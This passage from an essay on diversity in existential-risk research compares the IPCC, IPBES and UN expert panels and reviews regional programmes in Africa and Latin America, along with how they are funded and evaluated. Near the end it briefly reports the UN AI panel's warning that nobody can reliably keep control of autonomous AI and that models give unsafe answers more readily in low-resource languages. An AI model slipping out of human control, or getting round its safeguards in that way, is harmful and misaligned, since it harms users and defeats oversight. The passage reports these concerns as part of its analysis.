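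All IPCC meetings are in English. Only 65% of those surveyed agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully, and 76% agreed that colleagues who spoke or wrote English poorly were treated with respect. Debra Roberts, a South African co-chair of the sixth assessment, told Tandon that people from some cultures don't push to take the floor because their cultures consider it inappropriate to dominate a conversation. She also noticed that authors with the fewest resources dropped away during that cycle, which was unusually long and busy.

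Language and access to the literature are further limits. In principle authors can cite work in any UN language, but Saheb says in practice nearly everything cited is in English. She considers access a bigger barrier, because many journals charge for articles and universities in poorer countries often can't afford them. The IPCC gives some authors access through the UN Environment Programme, but Saheb found the system very complicated to use.

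Senior posts also still go disproportionately to the groups that began with an advantage. In most reports since the fourth assessment, women have held a smaller share of the posts that coordinate whole chapters than of ordinary lead authorships. Participants at the expert meeting that discussed the trust fund also proposed timing speakers, giving authors guidance on finding literature in other languages, and perhaps setting minimum numbers from underrepresented regions. They did not always agree, and these proposals are still recommendations.

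### Biodiversity and disaster reports

IPBES, which does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate, was founded in 2012 and copied much of the IPCC's procedure. Governments nominate most of its authors, and other organisations can supply up to a fifth. A panel of 25 scientists, five from each of the UN's regions, selects the authors. IPBES went further than the IPCC by also changing what its authors consult. In 2017 its member governments adopted a procedure for drawing on Indigenous and local knowledge, which includes workshops where Indigenous people discuss a report with its authors.

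The IPBES global assessment of 2019, by 145 authors from 50 countries, treated Indigenous lands as a main subject and concluded that nature was generally declining more slowly there than elsewhere. Scientists had already published evidence for this, so the workshops don't fully explain the coverage. But the contrast with the IPCC's brief and general coverage suggests that a procedure for consulting particular people about particular questions improves content more than a better regional balance among authors alone.

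The UN disaster-reduction office has published its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* since 2009. Its staff run the report and commission papers from outside specialists. Governments don't nominate the authors or approve the text line by line, which makes the process quicker and lets researchers who are out of favour at home contribute without a ministry's help. But no long series of author counts exists to show how broad the pool of contributors is.

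Commissions can also go to the usual places. The office commissioned its introduction to global catastrophic risk from Sundaram and Mani in Cambridge. Because the field is so concentrated, there may have been few other people who could have written it.

Disaster research has its own geographic imbalance. Many of the deadliest disasters happen in poorer countries, and foreign researchers often arrive afterwards to study them. In 2019 the geographer JC Gaillard and the sociologist Lori Peek called in *Nature* for a code of conduct requiring outsiders to respect local voices and work with local researchers. In geoscience, which includes the study of earthquakes, eruptions and floods along with much else, a 2020 study by Michael North and colleagues found that only about 30% of articles on Africa in leading journals had any African author.

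Some critics want existential-risk researchers to recruit from disaster studies. This would bring in people who know how to analyse vulnerability, but many would come from the same few rich countries. An institute in Cambridge could add three disaster researchers and still have nobody who has worked for an African or Asian relief agency.

### What existential-risk research could borrow

Government nomination of authors doesn't transfer to existential-risk research. The IPCC has 195 member states, which set its reports' outlines and are committed, to some degree, to the results. No comparable group of states has asked existential-risk researchers for anything, though governments have recently set up international panels on AI and on the effects of nuclear war. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which requires its disaster planners to consider such risks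 but gives other countries no say. Without government backing, even a varied panel of existential-risk researchers could not claim to represent anybody.

A group planning a book or a horizon scan could use other methods without a mandate. It could hold an open call with published criteria and ask universities, national science academies and disaster agencies to nominate people. It could also appoint one co-chair from a rich country and one from a low- or middle-income country. This would cost almost nothing and might affect the work more than adding people in less senior roles, provided that both co-chairs have to approve the outline. If the co-chair from Cambridge or Oxford had already written it, the other would have little to decide.

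The field's small literature, hardly any of it from Africa, is a harder obstacle. An assessment of existential risk might have 30 authors, 15 of them from low- and middle-income countries. If it covered only work that uses the field's own terms, most of those 15 would have no publications in the literature under review, like nearly half of the southern authors whom Hughes and Paterson studied. If it included chapters on past famines, epidemics, and failures of trade and government, they might have written some of the main sources. The organisers would therefore have to widen the subject before they chose the authors, and budget for translation.

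The field gets little from governments but has private donors, so money is a smaller problem than it looks. Flying 15 authors to four meetings at £3,000 a trip would cost £180,000. IPCC authors also give hundreds of hours, which is easy only for people with secure salaries, and the task group's respondents named lack of time more often than any other barrier (55%). Paying each of the 15 for 300 hours at £40 an hour would add £180,000. The total of £360,000 is less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018.

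Relying on one foundation would create a different problem, since critics already object that a few donors shape the field. An author might hesitate to call a donor's priorities mistaken if that donor had paid her flights and fees. Several donors could pay into a common fund and let an outside body, such as an academy of sciences, decide who received the money.

Private money is already widening participation in climate assessment at the junior level. According to ICTP, a research centre in Trieste, the medical charity Wellcome is supporting 57 early-career researchers from 28 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania as chapter scientists, who assist authors on the seventh assessment. Just over half are women. A similar scheme in existential-risk research would give newcomers the experience and contacts that Hughes and Paterson found valuable. However, junior assistants have little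 power over a text, and nobody yet knows how many of the 57 will return as authors.

Funding research before choosing authors might achieve more than the IPCC's method, which gives people seats without helping them build a literature of their own. It adds to both the literature and the pool of candidates. The Degrees Initiative (2025) funds scientists in poorer countries to study sunlight-dimming schemes. *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* lists the recipients who won places on the seventh assessment. They may have been strong candidates anyway, so the grants may not fully explain their selection.

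In a small field, widening authorship would also burden the newcomers. The IPCC chose from 3,771 nominees, but if only 20 African researchers worked on existential risk, every panel, conference and advisory board would invite the same 20, leaving them less time for the research that qualified them. Recruiting from neighbouring subjects would ease the load, as would running one large assessment every few years instead of many small panels.

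An existential-risk assessment could most easily copy the IPCC's practice of publishing author statistics, with some improvements. It could report its authors' citizenship, workplace, country of training and seniority, so that readers would know which kinds of breadth it had achieved. It could also record who proposed each chapter topic and which proposals the group dropped. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after each report, but its author statistics don't cover the ideas each person contributed. With such a record, readers could see whether new members had changed the agenda.

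## Efforts to widen participation in existential-risk research

In their review, Jehn and colleagues recommend widening the field through targeted mentoring, regional research centres, money reserved for researchers outside the most active countries, and closer links with disciplines that have a better gender balance. Small versions of all these already exist. Their organisers mostly report how participants rated a programme and what they planned to do next, so it is hard to tell what difference it made. The United Nations has also set up much more prominent expert panels on AI and on nuclear war, with members from every region.

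### Programmes outside the hubs

The best-documented regional programmes are small and young:

| Programme | Began | Money | Size | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking observatory | February 2023 | Donations | Four reports and four academic articles by the end of 2023 | Emergency appeal for funds, April 2025 |
| ILINA, Nairobi | By 2024 | Donations | A seminar and a three-month fellowship in 2024 | Recruited fellows for 2026 |
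| Condor Camp, Brazil | By 2023 | $953,662 from Open Philanthropy | 17 Brazilians at the third camp | Held a camp for 24 people in South Africa, November 2024 |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | Early 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation and other donors | 10 fellows for three months | First round ended in April 2026 |

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) proposes policies to governments in Spanish-speaking countries. It grew out of the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which ran a pilot in Spain, wrote a report on public risk management and signed an agreement to work with Madrid's city hall. ORCG wrote one of its first four reports with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. ORCG's *2024* describes a staff-led survey of what Latin American countries need to handle dangerous pathogens safely and prevent their misuse.

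This output did not bring secure funding. In April 2025 six people from the observatory, including Guillem Bas, posted an emergency call for support on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then donors had shifted much of their catastrophic-risk funding to AI, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters was also appealing for help to avoid cuts. A Latin American group that works on food and pandemics is vulnerable both because it is far from the main donors and because it studies subjects they currently favour less.

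ILINA looks for talented people across Africa. Its 2024 round invited undergraduates and recent graduates to work on animal welfare as well as global catastrophic risks. By 2026 the focus had narrowed to AI and catastrophic risks, with separate governance and technical tracks, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, the organisers write that they have helped Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but they give no numbers. In a sign of wider recognition, Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, represented Africa at a webinar on AI safety and the "global majority" held by Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank.

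Condor Camp gathers Brazilian students to discuss existential risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, Renan Araujo devised it as a research project at the organisation, whose incubation programme then developed it. In *Condor Camp*, published in June 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $301,197, and it later added $652,465. Seven of the 17 Brazilian participants in the third camp, held in Mexico City, came from FGV's school of applied mathematics, according to FGV's news item *Condor Camp*. The camp therefore added Brazilians to the field's talent pool, but many of them had the kind of training the field already has.

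Medina has published unusually detailed results on Manifund for the South African camp. Of the camp's 24 participants, eight applied for entry-level positions, and two reached later stages of selection. Six were building AI safety groups, including the first at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two took part in evaluations for the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5.

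Before the camp, 15 people named a lack of knowledge as a barrier to working on AI safety, and afterwards only eight did. But the number who worried about funding rose from five to ten, presumably because they had learned how few paid jobs were within their reach. None of these figures shows what the camp caused, because the organisers had picked able students who wanted to come, and some of them would have applied for fellowships anyway.

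The Cape Town fellowship addresses the worry about pay more directly. In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, of which 46% is a stipend. They had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, ten took part, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere. A shorter event, a hackathon on AI safety for the global South, took place in 2026. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey were trying to move into AI safety. As the organiser, he advises treating that figure with caution.

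### Mentoring, conferences and other disciplines

Some schemes support under-represented groups wherever they live. Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 for women and non-binary people in effective altruism, and Athena began in 2023 for women doing technical research on AI alignment. A mentor who works at an AI safety organisation can write the kind of reference that counted most in MATS's selection. But a newcomer who needs an insider's good opinion may be reluctant to criticise the insider's views.

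Jehn and colleagues point out that the field's main conferences, at Stanford and Cambridge, are out of reach for many researchers elsewhere. With support from the Centre for Effective Altruism, local organisers in the wider effective altruism movement have held conferences in Latin America, India and Nigeria, and students from Condor Camp attended the Latin American one. People in these regions can attend without an expensive flight or a visa application, but most attendees do not work on existential risk. Organisers can count the new contacts people make there, but a contact in another country helps little if nobody can hire the person who made it.

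Fellowships that recruit from other disciplines are rarer. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which employs one of Jehn's co-authors, has run a fellowship since 2022 that pairs researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences with mentors in AI safety. The fellowship suits defenders who want the field to hire people for their methods. However, a mentor will probably look for the parts of a social scientist's training that help with a problem the mentor is already working on, so an anthropologist who thinks it is the wrong problem may be harder to place.

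### Whether regional groups ask new questions

Research on food shows most clearly how the questions changed with the people asking them. Most earlier work on famine after a nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption examined how to feed the whole world, or how well islands such as New Zealand would cope. The Spanish-speaking group set out to study what tropical countries in Latin America could do, and in 2023 it published a plan for Argentina with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

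The best way to prepare for a loss of sunlight can differ a great deal between one country and the world as a whole. Argentina normally exports much of what it grows, so its government might be able to feed its own people and would then have to decide how much to keep selling to hungry neighbours. A tropical country that imports wheat would have to worry about losing those imports, and its farmers might have no seed for cold-tolerant crops. A commenter on *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* estimated that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico would gain more from such preparation than any other Latin American countries. A regional group can use this kind of ranking to decide where to start.

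The observatory still took its methods largely from the existing field, so it changed which places researchers studied more than how they studied them. A Canadian economist could also have studied Argentina, but a local group is also better placed to get plans adopted, because it writes in the officials' language and can keep in touch with them. Jehn and colleagues recommend regional centres partly for this reason, since many countries have no direct access to experts on global catastrophes.

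ILINA's research topics for 2025 are a more mixed case. One was what governments and people in the global South could do to steer AI development towards safety. Research on that question has a good chance of producing something new, because most writing on AI policy concerns countries with large AI companies to regulate. Another topic was how to make governments in the global South more concerned about existential risk from advanced AI. Africans who work on this topic would be helping to spread a conclusion that people in the hubs had already reached.

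### Existing priorities and distant funders

Critics can cite that second topic as evidence that regional programmes teach people to adopt the field's priorities. Even the open category on ILINA's list was for projects on ensuring that AI safety prevails, so a student who had concluded that famine or debt was a greater danger to humanity than AI would have had to apply elsewhere.

Organisers can reply that every programme needs a subject. Nobody expects a cancer fellowship to fund malaria research, and a student who finds the arguments about AI weak is free to say so and leave. Criticising the field effectively may also require knowing it well, since Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at its two best-known institutes. This reply is fair for a single fellowship, but it is less convincing when nearly every paid opening in a region is on the same subject, because a student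 who leaves then has nowhere else to study global catastrophes.

Funding has been insecure for some of these groups. ILINA was $79,950 short of its target on Manifund and received its donations through a sponsor in Berkeley. Condor Camp depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. The observatory's emergency appeal shows how quickly a group can get into trouble when foreign donors change their minds about which risks matter.

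Donors appear to tolerate criticism. Open Philanthropy paid for a review in which Jehn and colleagues criticised the field's makeup and asked for more research on subjects other than AI. But donors can shape a field without censoring anyone, by choosing which subjects to fund. Local institutions would offer some protection from this influence. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* lists planned honours courses in AI safety, one of them interdisciplinary and focused on Africa. A course that a university teaches every year does not need a new grant for each group of students, though these courses would still be about AI.

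### International panels

Governments have given seats to a wider range of countries than donors have. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, has an advisory panel with representatives from about 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Because governments nominate the advisers, a range of countries is guaranteed the chance to comment on the report, but other people draft it.

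The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI every year. The panel's members write its assessments themselves. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during a five-week open call. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, weighing expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, and giving some consideration to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, a far more even balance than among authors in existential-risk research.

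The nationalities listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* break down by the UN's regional groups as follows:

| Regional group | Members | Share of panel | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others (including the United States, Canada and Australia) | 15 | 37.5% | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 58% |
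| Africa | 8 | 20% | 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 4% |

Western countries' share of the members is still about three times their share of the world's population, and Asia's is less than half of its population share, partly because India and China are limited to two members each, the same as Latvia. Even so, only three members (7.5%) are American or British, far below the two countries' share of publications on existential risk.

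As with the IPCC, counting members by nationality overstates how many work outside rich countries. Menna El-Assady, the Egyptian member, is an assistant professor in Zurich, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria works at a Canadian university. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

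The General Assembly also voted in December 2024 to set up a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, which France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed. The Secretary-General appointed the members in 2025, again seeking a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, and they are due to report in 2027. Their report will be a good test of whether a broad panel treats the subject differently, for example by giving more space to countries that would not be bombed but would lose their food imports.

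### Whether breadth changed the findings

In the AI panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), members warn that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophe. Scientists from 37 countries gave this worry, which is central to the field, a prominent place alongside jobs, mental health and human rights, so broad membership evidently did not push it aside.

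A group of English speakers from rich countries could easily have missed some of the panel's other findings. AI models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also fail to fit local kinds of misuse, such as an AI-powered mobile-money scam in an East African language. A company that tests its models only in English would miss both problems. The panel also notes that the evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings, so it had the same difficulty as the IPCC's southern authors in assessing a literature with little coverage of much of the world.

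It is hard to show that the members' backgrounds produced these findings. Two members, Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates, who has worked on AI in African languages, and Anna Korhonen, a Finn at Cambridge, helped write two of the papers that the panel cites on language gaps. Their expertise explains the findings better than their nationality does. The General Assembly had also given the panel a mandate that covered far more than catastrophic risk, and in April the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, had urged it to address their priorities, including how countries share the benefits of AI. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, had already discussed the global divide in AI research in January 2025. The panel's broad membership therefore did not introduce these subjects, though it may have given them more space.

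The mandate also limits what the panel can achieve, however broad its membership. Governments restricted the panel to non-military AI before anyone had applied for a seat, so it cannot assess the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, which the existential-risk researchers in the 2024 horizon scan listed as a neglected danger.

### The charge of tokenism

Such seats may be token, because an institution can fill them with people from many countries without changing how it works. The bad experiences of some IPCC authors lend this concern some support. Members of the UN panel, however, elected their own co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and had full discretion over the text, which gives them more power than representatives who comment on other people's drafts.

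It is less clear how much of that power each member has. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. When the General Assembly appointed the members, by 117 votes to 2, the British delegate urged them to publish how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel's report expresses a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Unless the panel publishes its disagreements, a reader can't tell whether a member from Burkina Faso failed to persuade the others or agreed with them from the start.

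Another reply, which an IPCC contributor made about climate reports, is that a representative panel has more influence even if its findings are the same. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, and Mexico regretted that the United States had forced a vote on the appointments, which suggests that many governments value such a panel. But its members serve as individuals, so they don't represent their countries' citizens in the way the argument about legitimacy requires. A panel can hardly speak for citizens while being fully independent of their governments. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, and rich countries refused in order to protect the panel's independence.

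### What an evaluation would have to measure

Jehn and colleagues also call for research projects on the field's lack of diversity. An evaluation of existing programmes would be a good start, and it would need a comparison group. When organisers have more good applicants than places, they could draw lots for the last few places and follow both winners and losers for at least three years. Ratings at the end of a camp could not replace this, since people can enjoy a week in Cape Town or Mexico City without changing their careers.

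An evaluation would need more participants than any one programme can supply. If 20% of good applicants would be working on existential risk three years later without help, and 40% after a fellowship, an evaluator would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The South African Condor Camp had 24 participants and the Cape Town fellowship ten, so several programmes would have to keep the same records and pool them. Evaluators could also use the results to estimate the cost of each additional researcher. At $20,500 per fellow, that would be about $100,000 if the effect were 20 percentage points and about $400,000 if it were five.

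Counting the people who enter the field would miss much of what the critics care about, so the evaluator should also record where each person works, to see whether a programme builds up research in its region or mainly helps people to leave. As in the study proposed for MATS applicants, participants could report every year which dangers they consider most important and explain any change. If most of them moved towards their mentors' priorities, independent judges could read the explanations to see whether participants had met new evidence or had only learned what funders would pay for.

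To find out whether newcomers bring new questions, judges could look in each person's later work for subjects that appear in neither the programme's syllabus nor the mentors' publications. They could then check whether anyone else in the field had cited or funded that work. The study of American doctoral theses suggests that this second step matters.

The simplest measure for a panel would be to ask each member, before the first meeting, to list the findings the report ought to contain, and then to compare the lists with the published text to see whose concerns were included. It is too late for the UN's AI panel to do this for its first assessment, but its next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. The panel could collect the lists before drafting begins and publish them with the finished report,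 without names if members prefer.
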